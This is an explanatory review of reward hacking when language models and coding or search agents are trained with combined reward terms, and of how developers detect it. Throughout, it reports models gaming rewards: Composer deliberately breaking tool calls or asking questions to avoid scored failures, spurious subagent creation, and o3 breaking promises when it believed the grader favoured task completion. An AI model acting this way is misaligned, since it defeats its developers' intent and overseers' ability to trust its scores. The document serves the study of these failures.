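Li and colleagues' brevity term has a fixed length threshold, and it collapsed under every rule except the gate. This contradicts the claim by Lee and colleagues, whose experiments varied the penalty on wrong answers, that a reward with such a threshold is immune to collapse. Yuan and colleagues' length term also has a fixed threshold, giving full marks up to 2,800 tokens and falling to zero at 3,000, so 50-token and 2,500-token answers earn the same length reward.

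Lee and colleagues' argument is partly sound, because a threshold ignores differences of a few tokens between wrong answers unless the answers fall on opposite sides of it. For example, a wrong answer that is the only one in its group of eight under 200 tokens gets the largest possible advantage.

Such groups were common in Li and colleagues' runs. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved about 7 per cent of the held-out problems on a single attempt. If the training problems were similar, at least 57 per cent of groups of eight contained no correct answer at the start of training. About 2 per cent of the model's answers were under 200 tokens, so roughly one group in six contained at least one answer that short.

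The most important difference between the runs that collapsed and those that did not is that the collapsed runs rewarded wrong answers. TAG used the same 200-token threshold, models and problems, and it did not collapse. The choice of threshold also matters. When the models trained on correctness alone, about 86 per cent of the smaller model's correct answers and 77 per cent of the larger model's were 200 tokens or longer, so the limit ruled out most of the solutions that had worked. A limit well above the usual length of a correct answer would affect only excessively long responses.

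A length term that does not favour short answers over medium ones can still encourage short guesses on hard problems, as Yuan and colleagues' run shows. Their untrained model's length score averaged only 26 out of 100 on AIME, so most of its answers there ran close to the limit or past it. An answer that reaches the limit also loses the format reward, because it never closes its answer block. A short guess avoids both losses, so the length and format terms together favoured answers that were sure to finish.

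The experiments so far fit a simple division, although they used different models and problems.

| | Paid for wrong answers too | Paid for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Every token counts | Collapsed in all three of Lee and colleagues' runs | Collapsed in one of Lee and colleagues' two runs; lower accuracy in all four of Yuan, Xie and colleagues' set-ups |
| Only a threshold counts | Collapsed in Li and colleagues' and Yuan and colleagues' runs | No collapse in Li and colleagues' runs, but some loss of accuracy |

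A threshold removes the incentive to keep shortening answers that are already short enough, and a gate removes the incentive to give up on answering correctly. Lee and colleagues' correct-only bonus used only a gate, while Li and colleagues' equal sum used only a threshold.

### Gates in agents that use tools

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares gated and ungated rewards for tool-calling agents. It scores each call on its tool name, argument names and argument values, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In the gated version, a call with the wrong tool name scores zero, and the argument values count only if the argument names are right. With the same weights and no gate, a call to the wrong tool with matching arguments would earn 0.6.

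They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with this reward, and it reached 72.2 per cent on API-Bank, a test of tool use, compared with 65.3 per cent with an earlier additive reward and 64.8 per cent with an all-or-nothing reward. The gated reward therefore did better than the additive reward, which gave credit too easily, and the all-or-nothing reward, which gave it too rarely. Part of the gap may come from other differences between the rewards, since the additive one came from a separate project. The gated reward also has a loophole, because it matches each required call with the best of the agent's calls and does not penalise the others. An agent could therefore submit several versions of a call and receive credit for the best one. Tian and colleagues' recall reward, which also ignored wasted calls, led to runaway calling.

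Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, gate a bonus for searching. They wanted a search agent to keep rewording its queries when a search engine missed the right page. A judge model gives the final answer a grade y of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the main part of the reward is

R = 0.9y × (1 + min(0.005N, 0.15))

where N is the number of tool calls. Penalties for bad formatting and repetition come off this total. A fully correct answer earns 0.9 with no calls and at most 1.035, which it reaches at 30 calls. A wrong answer earns nothing however much the agent searched. The bonus also never lifts a worse answer above a better one, because an answer graded 0.75 earns at most 0.776.

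The gate still leaves some incentive to waste calls. If all 16 attempts at an easy question are fully correct, their rewards differ mainly in the number of calls, and group normalisation turns that difference into a full-strength signal. Training then favours making up to 30 calls on a question that needs one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a bonus for correct answers that used an image tool.

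The 9-billion-parameter agent scored 0.598 on XBench, a test of web research, compared with 0.511 before training, and improved by 0.039 and 0.021 on two other tests. Nong and colleagues did not train an agent without the gate or without the bonus, so these gains cannot be attributed to the gate. Their other comparisons suggest that the gate mattered less than how they managed the agent's memory. The full method keeps only the five most recent tool results in view. With the same gated bonus but every result in view, the agent ended below the untrained model on all three tests. It also made 29.5 tool calls per question, compared with 54.9 under the full method. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so it cannot explain the higher number.

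Other designs gate the efficiency reward instead of the effort reward. *MMDynOpt-Agent* (2026) rewards the agent for staying within a budget only if the format is valid and the answer's quality score exceeds a threshold. It argues that the gate lets the agent learn one thing at a time, but this argument does not establish how often poor answers pass the threshold.

### What a gate needs

A gate depends on the primary term more than a sum does, because it makes every other reward conditional on that term. Li and colleagues' gate countered a flawed auxiliary term, the bonus for negative answers, only because the answer key controlling the gate was sound. If the primary term has a loophole, the gate adds to the reward for exploiting it. Suppose a model could predict the tests for a coding problem and wrote a program that printed stored answers. The program would pass and run fast, so with λ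 = 1 it would receive a reward of 1, while a slower program that actually solved the problem would receive 0.5.

A program can check the primary reward term for mathematics, code with unit tests and short factual questions. A judge model is less reliable. The judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments gave high scores to wrong answers, so a gate that relied on it would have given those answers the auxiliary bonuses as well. Nong and colleagues guard against one way of exploiting a judge by instructing theirs to ignore any commands inside an answer.

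The designer also has to gate on the right term. If brevity controlled the gate, a short wrong answer would earn 0.5 and a long correct one would earn nothing. TAG selects the term automatically from short trial runs, and it selected correctness in every setting Li and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that the method assumes a single primary term, so it does not cover agents with two equally important goals, such as being right and declining to answer when the evidence is missing.

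For search agents, a strict gate on correctness conflicts with one of the main reasons for adding process rewards, because the agent gets no reward on questions it always gets wrong. Partial credit, as in Nong and colleagues' five grades, reduces this problem but also rewards some wrong answers.

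## Reports from companies that train agents at scale

Most of the controlled experiments used small models and reward terms that researchers chose in order to study them. Companies report hacks that arose while they were training models to sell or release. These models have up to a trillion parameters and are trained on rewards with more terms.

### Attempts that Cursor's reward did not count

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Composer, which edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions. The company releases a version of the model, converts these reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, this training made Composer's edits 2.28 per cent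 more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less common.

Composer found two ways to avoid a bad score, one of which was to make invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, and never received a negative reward for those tasks.

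Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and the agent has a 20 per cent chance of success. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores nothing. Broken calls were discarded before they reached the training algorithm, so they could not have taught the agent this habit directly. It probably learned the habit indirectly. When training makes a failed attempt less likely, every other response becomes slightly more likely, including a broken call, and no penalty offset that increase for broken calls.

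Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and treating them as negative. In the example above, the agent would still do better by taking a penalty of 0.5 for a broken call than by making an honest attempt, so the penalty for a broken call has to be at least as large as the penalty for a failure.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by answering risky requests with a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a flat penalty on questions would have been a poor remedy. Because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the agent edited. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the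 reward to stabilise the rate, but they do not describe the quirk or the change.

In both cases the agent gained by keeping an attempt from being scored. Changing the weights on the reward terms would not have helped much, because the agent could still have avoided any penalty the same way.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also easier to catch, because users complain when the agent fails them, while a simulated test only records a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but the two incidents happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. A user who received a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but the software had discarded that evidence.

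### Many small rewards for one coding agent

Cursor trains a version of Composer on simulated coding tasks before releasing it to users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes this stage for a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. The main reward is for solving the task, but Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and penalises poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished.

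The team watched for unexpected behaviour and added further rewards when it found some. In one case the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments. In another it stopped using its other tools and did everything through the terminal. The report does not explain either behaviour. The comments may be connected with the length penalty, which depends on a weighted combination of the number of tokens in reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final message, the number of calls and the number of turns. If reasoning tokens have a higher weight than tool-call tokens, an agent could reduce its penalty by moving its reasoning into the files it edits.

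The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q control how the curve bends. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the hundredth costs 0.10. The agent therefore has a strong reason to be quick on a task that needs two tool calls and little reason to cut short one that needs two hundred. Cursor credits penalties of this kind with teaching the model to make several tool calls at once.

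According to the report, the penalty applies whether or not the agent succeeds. Li and colleagues' small models collapsed under a brevity reward that worked the same way, but Composer 2's scores on held-out tasks rose steadily throughout training. The report includes no run without the penalty or with a different one, so it does not show whether the curve, the model's size or the mix of tasks made the difference.

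A later model shows that the main reward term can fail too. Cursor creates training tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program, then trains the model to rebuild it, using the program's tests as the reward. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. On another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Gating the auxiliary terms on the tests would not have discouraged these workarounds, because the tests passed.

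### Paying an orchestrator to create subagents

Moonshot's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) contains the clearest published example of a combined reward for an agent at this scale. Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them in parallel. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions, and the orchestrator treats their output much as a search agent treats search results. This avoids having to decide which agent deserves credit, which is difficult because some subagents may fail even when the final answer is correct, or succeed when it is wrong.

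The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The performance term r_perf scores the result of the whole task. The parallel term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Moonshot added it to counter what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. An orchestrator that has not learned to delegate well gains little from its first attempts, so rewarding only the result can leave it working alone.

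The parallel term is easy to exploit because creating a subagent is far easier than dividing a task sensibly. If each subagent added 0.02 to the reward, an orchestrator that created 30 of them and then answered wrongly would still receive 0.6. Moonshot uses the term "spurious parallelism" for creating many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, and describes it as reward hacking.

The team uses the finishing term r_finish to counter this. It rewards the rate at which subagents complete their assigned subtasks, so an orchestrator gains little from it by handing out 30 vague or impossible jobs. But an orchestrator that asked 30 subagents for trivial, useless facts would still earn the full reward from both auxiliary terms, because only the performance term measures whether the subtasks helped.

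Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training so that the final agent optimises the performance term alone. The company's Kimi website describes this as encouraging parallel work early and then shifting the emphasis to success on the task. The terms weighted by λ₁ and λ₂ resemble the tool bonuses in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which also rewarded an action whether or not it was useful. Neither term has the form that would leave the best policy unchanged, so while either weight is positive, the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one that does the task best. Once both weights are zero, a useless subagent adds no reward.

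In Li and colleagues' constraint experiment, the model settled on short guesses before the weight on brevity reached zero, and it never recovered. An orchestrator that had settled on spurious parallelism might similarly produce too few sensible divisions of the work for the performance term to reinforce. The finishing term helps by limiting bad habits while the parallel term still counts.

Moonshot also changed how it measures time. It limits an agent by critical steps, which are the orchestrator's steps at each stage plus those of the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 4, 6 and 10 steps and the orchestrator takes 1, the stage counts as 11 critical steps, although the agents took 21 steps in all. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 5 steps reduces the count to 7. Adding ten more subagents that take 3 steps each does not change it. The measure neither rewards nor penalises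 useless subagents, so a developer who also wants to limit total compute would need another term.

Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose smoothly during training. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, a single agent scored 72.7 and the swarm scored 79.0. Moonshot reports that the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster. The whole system worked, but these results don't establish that the finishing term stopped the hacking or that the weights had to reach zero, because Moonshot's account of the reward includes no run without those features. It also doesn't give the weights or the schedule, so readers can't tell how much of the growth in parallel work came after the bonus for it had ended.

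### A token budget that switches on and off

The same report describes a reward for using fewer tokens. Moonshot had found that models trained under a strict token budget kept their reasoning short even when they later had room for more, and so failed on complex problems, which it calls length-overfitting. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one, the reward depends only on the result. In the other, a correct answer that exceeds the budget for its question earns no reward if the model's average accuracy on that question has reached a threshold.

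Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, the budget is 3,000 tokens, and the model writes eight answers to a question. If six are correct, a correct 4,000-token answer gets a reward of 0. If only three are correct, the budget does not apply and the same answer gets a reward of 1.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the minimum rule gave no reward to long correct answers, which led to collapse. Toggle differs in two ways that probably matter. First, Moonshot sets each budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's own correct answers at the start of training, so some of those answers fit within it. Second, the accuracy condition removes the limit on questions where the model would be most likely to guess quickly.

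On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30 per cent with almost no loss of performance. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, answers to general science questions also became shorter and slightly less accurate.

### A speed bonus that the model did not visibly exploit

Parallel work does not always lead to hacking. In Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, a group at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to split its reasoning on mathematics problems into threads that run at the same time. A correct answer earns 1 plus a speed bonus of

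min(0.5 × (1 − longest/total), 0.2)

where "total" is the number of tokens in all the threads together and "longest" is the number on the longest path, which determines how long the user waits. A wrong answer earns nothing.

The bonus depends on the ratio of tokens on the longest path to total tokens, so a model can raise it without becoming faster. If an answer has 20,000 total tokens and 15,000 on the longest path, the bonus is 0.125. Adding 5,000 tokens of redundant work in another thread raises it to the maximum of 0.2, but the user waits just as long.

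Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence that their model did this. They credit three things:

- Supervised training came first, on examples of sensible division, so the model did not have to discover parallel work by chasing the bonus.
- Each answer had a limit of 40,000 tokens in total, which rules out thousands of trivial threads.
- The bonus was small and capped, so correctness dominated the reward.

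The reported figures suggest that the trained model did not learn to pad its answers. On AIME 2024, it averaged 21,100 tokens in total and 16,900 on the longest path, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.10. Padding would probably have brought the bonus close to the cap. Across six mathematics tests, its accuracy was 71.9 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent for a model trained to reason in sequence, and its longest path was 13 per cent shorter.

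They also compared training algorithms, and the results on the same competition were quite different when they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Total tokens | Longest path | Approximate bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | 79.9 | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.10 |
| With the division | 74.8 | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.19 |

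The last column is calculated from the average lengths. With the division, the model earned almost the maximum bonus but was slower and less accurate, which looks very much like the inflation that Lian and colleagues did not find in their main run. They attribute this to groups in which every answer is correct, where the division makes the small bonus count in full. Both runs had the three safeguards, so the safeguards were not enough by themselves.

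The Composer 2 team also leaves out the division, for the same reason, and Moonshot's published training formula for Kimi K2.5 subtracts the group's average reward without dividing. These choices support the proofs and small experiments, since both teams had a commercial reason to find what worked. Omitting the division does not always prevent collapse, which still occurred in Li and colleagues' experiments when correctness and brevity had equal weights.

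### Faulty tests that look like a faulty reward

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trains a coding agent called KAT-Coder. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-layer reward. The largest part depends on passing every test, both the tests that expose the bug and the tests that check the rest of the program still works. Penalties for repeated text, malformed tool calls and too many parallel calls apply whether the agent succeeds or fails. A failed attempt can also earn partial credit for finding the right files and passing some of the tests.

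Partial credit helps the agent learn from tasks it cannot yet solve, but it could also reward an agent for doing nothing, because the tests of existing behaviour already pass before the agent starts. If the credit is the share of tests passed, and a task has 3 tests that expose the bug and 47 that check everything else, an agent that changes nothing gets 94 per cent of the credit. The report does not mention such an exploit. The full score for solving the task should outweigh partial credit when the agent has a fair chance of success, so the risk is greatest on the hardest tasks.

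Kuaishou's more important finding is that faults in the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's code runs, can look like problems with the learning algorithm. Training of an earlier version often crashed or improved only slowly, and the team blamed the algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. They then examined a sample of early attempts and found that about 16 per cent contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Some of these errors gave the tests the wrong settings and reversed the verdict on 6 to 7 per cent of samples. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2 per cent and training collapses became about a tenth as common.

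When accuracy falls while an agent trains on several reward terms, the cause may therefore be a software fault. Verma's search agent could also have had such a fault, though Verma blamed its failure on adding the terms together. Controlled comparisons are less exposed to this problem because a fault in the shared software should affect every rule for combining rewards.

### What the companies leave out

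Companies describe only the hacks they noticed and, usually, fixed. They leave out hacks that they found embarrassing or thought would be useful to competitors. A company that published two incidents may therefore have had fewer than a company that published none.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found that Moonshot has published the clearest account of training an orchestrator. Public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes how those products run several agents, but not whether the companies train the coordination with reinforcement learning. Zhang also treats the companies' performance figures as claims that outsiders have not reproduced.

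The reports differ in how much detail they publish. Lian and colleagues give the scale and cap of their bonus and have released their code, so others can test their explanation. Moonshot gives the formulas but not the weights, and Cursor describes two hacks but not the formula they exploited. An outsider could build a similar reward from either company's account, but if the results differed, they could not tell whether the cause was the idea or a different weight.

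The companies also change many things at once. Cursor changed its reward while it was updating the model several times a day on new user requests, so the recovery in editing rates is reasonable evidence that the change worked, but not a controlled test. Training a trillion-parameter model twice to isolate the effect of one reward term is expensive, and a product team has little reason to do it.

### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

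The hacks above exploit particular flaws. A model could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader wants and doing that. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2 describes a model that sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. That is an anecdote, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for the habit directly. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, had access to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in one training run, before any safety training.

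When a grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model's behaviour doesn't show whether it is following the grader or the developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader preferred one thing and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies behave differently, each matching its grader's stated preference, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader. The documents described preferences but never how a model had acted, so the model could not simply copy behaviour from them.

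The two preferences must oppose each other. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed one party's stated preference at a time, and models assumed that the other parties shared it. A model that learned only that the grader liked a coding style might then use that style to please users.

In one test, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent broke its promise.

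| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed the reverse. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, showed a similar pattern.

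Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 kinds of coding task. On average, the late version chose the grader's preferred style more often than the early version did when users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law called for a different one. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear in short programming problems and in the promise test, but mixed in two of the other main tests, including the one closest to ordinary software work.

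They then applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the test files. On short problems that involved a choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Practising one hack had made both models more responsive to graders in general.

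A reward term for honesty or faithfulness may teach the model to be honest only when it thinks honesty is being scored, and the training reward would look the same as if the model were always honest. The experiment did not vary the reward, so it does not show that having several terms causes this. It also covers only one training run of one family of models on mostly short tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

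Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports the company publishes with its models. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

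## How hacking is detected during and after training

Reward rises both when an agent improves and when it games the reward, so developers need other measurements to tell the two apart. Some tests use curves that every training run produces, while others require extra training runs or access to the model's internal activations.

### Separate curves and a held-out score

The simplest test is to plot each reward term separately and regularly score the agent on questions outside the training set, using a measure of the real goal. In the collapse into short wrong answers that Yuan and colleagues reported, the combined reward rose while accuracy fell, and only separate curves could show both. In most of Li and colleagues' failed runs, the auxiliary term rose before accuracy fell, so a sudden jump in an easy term is itself a warning sign.

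A training run can go wrong even when its auxiliary curve looks normal. When Li and colleagues rewarded negative answers using the minimum rule, the smaller model gave negative answers about 4 per cent of the time, as it did when trained on correctness alone, but its accuracy on a single attempt was 0.215 instead of 0.310. The rule gave a reward only on problems whose correct answer was negative, roughly one in twenty, so the model had little to learn from on the rest.

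A test set that the agent mostly fails can also hide the loss of accuracy caused by reward hacking. On very hard problems, which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved about 6 per cent of the time before training, optimising an equally weighted sum of rewards cut its answers to about eight tokens. Accuracy was still 0.172, compared with 0.201 for correctness-only training, a gap barely larger than the noise. On easier problems, the same kind of collapse left accuracy at 0.26 to 0.29, compared with 0.766.

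The training reward can mislead even when it has only one term. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one mathematics problem each, with a reward for correct answers. Seven of the ten copies that trained on hard problems learned to solve their problem at least 98 per cent of the time. On the MATH-500 test, those seven scored between 48.0 and 71.4 per cent, and three of them scored below the untrained model's 64.0 per cent.

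*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) compares the reward that agents see while playing small grid-based games with a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. The table gives average scores for some of the models, which had no training on the games, and the approximate maximum hidden score.

| Game | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score | Maximum hidden score |
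|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 40 |
| Watering tomatoes | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 15 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 45 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 45 |
| Interruption | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 | 40 |

In the first game, the agent took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, and its visible reward was about twice its hidden score. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly. Its hidden score was still higher than its visible reward, so checking for visible rewards above hidden scores would have missed the exploit. Comparing GPT-5-mini with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, makes the exploit obvious.

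A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In the interruption game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it did not avoid the square that shuts it down, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. Finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and an entropy term did not fix the problem.

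Held-out testing takes computing time, and small tests are noisy. With 500 questions and accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 2 points. Tests also have to be frequent, since Yuan and colleagues' model collapsed within five steps. Held-out scores can also miss some problems. Exact match, for example, cannot show whether a search agent used its documents.

### Response length as an early warning

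Average response length is easy to record and can change before accuracy does. In one of the single-problem runs in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the model learned to give only the final answer to a geometry problem that needed several steps of reasoning. The answer was correct, so it earned the same reward as a full solution. Average length fell from 510.7 tokens at step 1 to 45.7 at step 58, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell later, from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 39.8 to 25.3 per cent on the AMC competition.

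The reward had no length term, so this warning sign is not limited to models trained to be brief. The run is a clear example of length falling first, but it is one run on one problem, which the researchers chose because it did harm, so it does not show how often that happens. In Lee and colleagues' sweep of length penalties, models also shortened their reasoning before they lost accuracy.

Responses can also become shorter because the model has improved. Training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on easy problems also shortened its responses, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.0 to 67.6 per cent. Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model became briefer and far more accurate when trained on correctness alone, whereas adding the brevity term with equal weight shrank its answers to nine tokens. It is therefore worth reading some responses and running the held-out test early when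 length falls, and stopping the run if responses shrink to almost nothing.

Monitoring length misses hacks that do not change it. For example, an agent that makes one pointless search per question may write as much as one that searches for good reasons. A search agent's total length also includes retrieved text, so longer search results could hide a collapse in reasoning unless developers record the lengths of reasoning, queries and answers separately.

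### Training each term alone

Li and colleagues' isolated-drift probe tests the reward terms before the main training begins. Its purpose is to choose the term that controls their gate, but it also shows which terms a model can satisfy through unusual behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Make one copy of the starting model for each reward term.
2. Train each copy on its term alone for 300 steps of GRPO.
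3. Have each trained copy answer 256 held-out prompts.
4. Measure how much more likely each answer is under the trained copy than under the starting model.

The drift is

drift = average of log(p_trained(y) / p_start(y)) / average number of tokens

where y is an answer written by the trained copy. This is the reverse KL divergence per token. Dividing by length matters because a copy trained for brevity may write nine tokens while one trained for correctness writes hundreds. The term with the smallest drift becomes the primary term, and the main training starts again from the original model.

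The probe is based on the assumption that a shortcut is usually something the starting model almost never does. If rewarding a term alone makes the model adopt a rare behaviour, such as answering every problem with a negative number, the drift is large. The table gives results for two Qwen3 models. The last column gives the ratio Li and colleagues obtained with the forward KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's answers instead.

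| Model and auxiliary term | Drift, auxiliary term | Drift, correctness | Ratio | Ratio with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.7B, program under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| 1.7B, program under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| 4B, brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 4B, negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
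| 4B, program under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| 4B, program under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

In every row, the auxiliary term drifted further than correctness, 2.8 to 23 times as far on mathematics and 12 to 21 times as far on programming. Each probe uses batches an eighth the size of the main run's and 300 steps instead of 500, so it processes about 7.5 per cent as many attempts.

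The smallest ratio may be within the noise. The correctness term was the same in both mathematics settings, yet its drift in the 4-billion-parameter model was 1.01 in one probe and 0.52 in the other. Dividing the drift for negative answers by 1.01 instead of 0.52 would lower the ratio from 2.8 to 1.4. Repeating each probe with different random seeds would show how reliable the ranking is.

Li and colleagues also warn that low drift does not guarantee that a term agrees with the real goal. In their three-action model, a probe that learns to always choose one action has a drift of −log p, where p is the starting model's probability of that action. If the starting model guesses briefly on 10 per cent of attempts and works through the problem on 5 per cent, the drift is 2.3 for brevity and 3.0 for correctness, so the method would choose brevity. A term that no response earns would produce no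 drift, because GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

Probe drift is a particular concern for search agents. A model that has rarely used a search tool has to change its behaviour a great deal to answer correctly, so the correctness probe could drift further than a probe for an easy formatting rule. Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming, not on agents that call tools.

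### Why forward KL misses new behaviour

Both KL divergences compare the trained model with the starting one, but one averages over the trained model's answers and the other over the starting model's. Suppose training raises the probability of a shortcut to 50 per cent and leaves the model's other answers in the same proportions to one another. The table gives both divergences per response for two starting probabilities of the shortcut.

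| Starting probability of the shortcut | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.21 | 0.69 |

When half of the trained model's answers contain the shortcut, ordinary answers become half as likely. Forward KL uses answers from the starting model, which almost never contain the shortcut, so it is log 2, or 0.69, however strange the new behaviour is. Reverse KL uses answers from the trained model, so it rises as the shortcut becomes less likely under the starting model.

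This explains the most misleading result in the last column of the earlier table. In the 4-billion-parameter model, forward KL was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity look like the safer term.

Li and colleagues also simulated cases in which ordinary answers drift for harmless reasons while a new behaviour appears. Reverse KL clearly detected the new behaviour in 63 per cent of cases and forward KL in 22 per cent, across a range of drifts and sizes of the new behaviour. These figures come from simple bell-shaped distributions, so they are not detection rates for language models.

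Forward KL is more sensitive than reverse KL when a model stops doing something. In Li and colleagues' simulation of a model that lost one of its two behaviours, forward KL was 8.31 and reverse KL only 0.69. Reverse KL could therefore easily miss tool avoidance, such as when an agent that used to search on half its questions stops searching. A developer worried about both failures needs both measures.

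Separate probes are more informative than a single total for the whole model. Wang, Tian and colleagues note that KL divergence combines all changes, good and bad, into one number, and that severe over-optimisation can occur even when training limits that number.

### The spread of tool calls

For an agent with several tools, a developer can measure how evenly it uses them. Ma, Huang and colleagues calculate the normalised entropy

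H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. During training, H fell steadily for DeepResearcher, the agent rewarded for format and correctness, and settled at an intermediate level for the agent trained with Proof-of-Use. DeepResearcher+, a separate version retrained with more tools, made 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and 3.2 per cent to the browser. If one other tool received the rest, H for that version was about 0.22.

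The measure requires only a count of tool calls, but a low value is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped using tools it needs, or it may have learned that web search answers most of its questions. A high value doesn't show that the agent is using its tools well, because an agent that calls every tool in turn and ignores the results would score 1. For an agent with one tool, the formula divides by zero.

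A more informative test is whether an agent's tool use changes when the task does. Ma, Huang and colleagues gave the agents biomedical questions, then added a tool irrelevant to those questions. The original DeepResearcher's pattern of calls hardly changed, and the irrelevant tool lowered its score on the BioASQ test from 38.9 to 31.8. The Proof-of-Use agent varied its calls more, and its score fell less, from 45.6 to 43.9.

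### Altering what the agent retrieved

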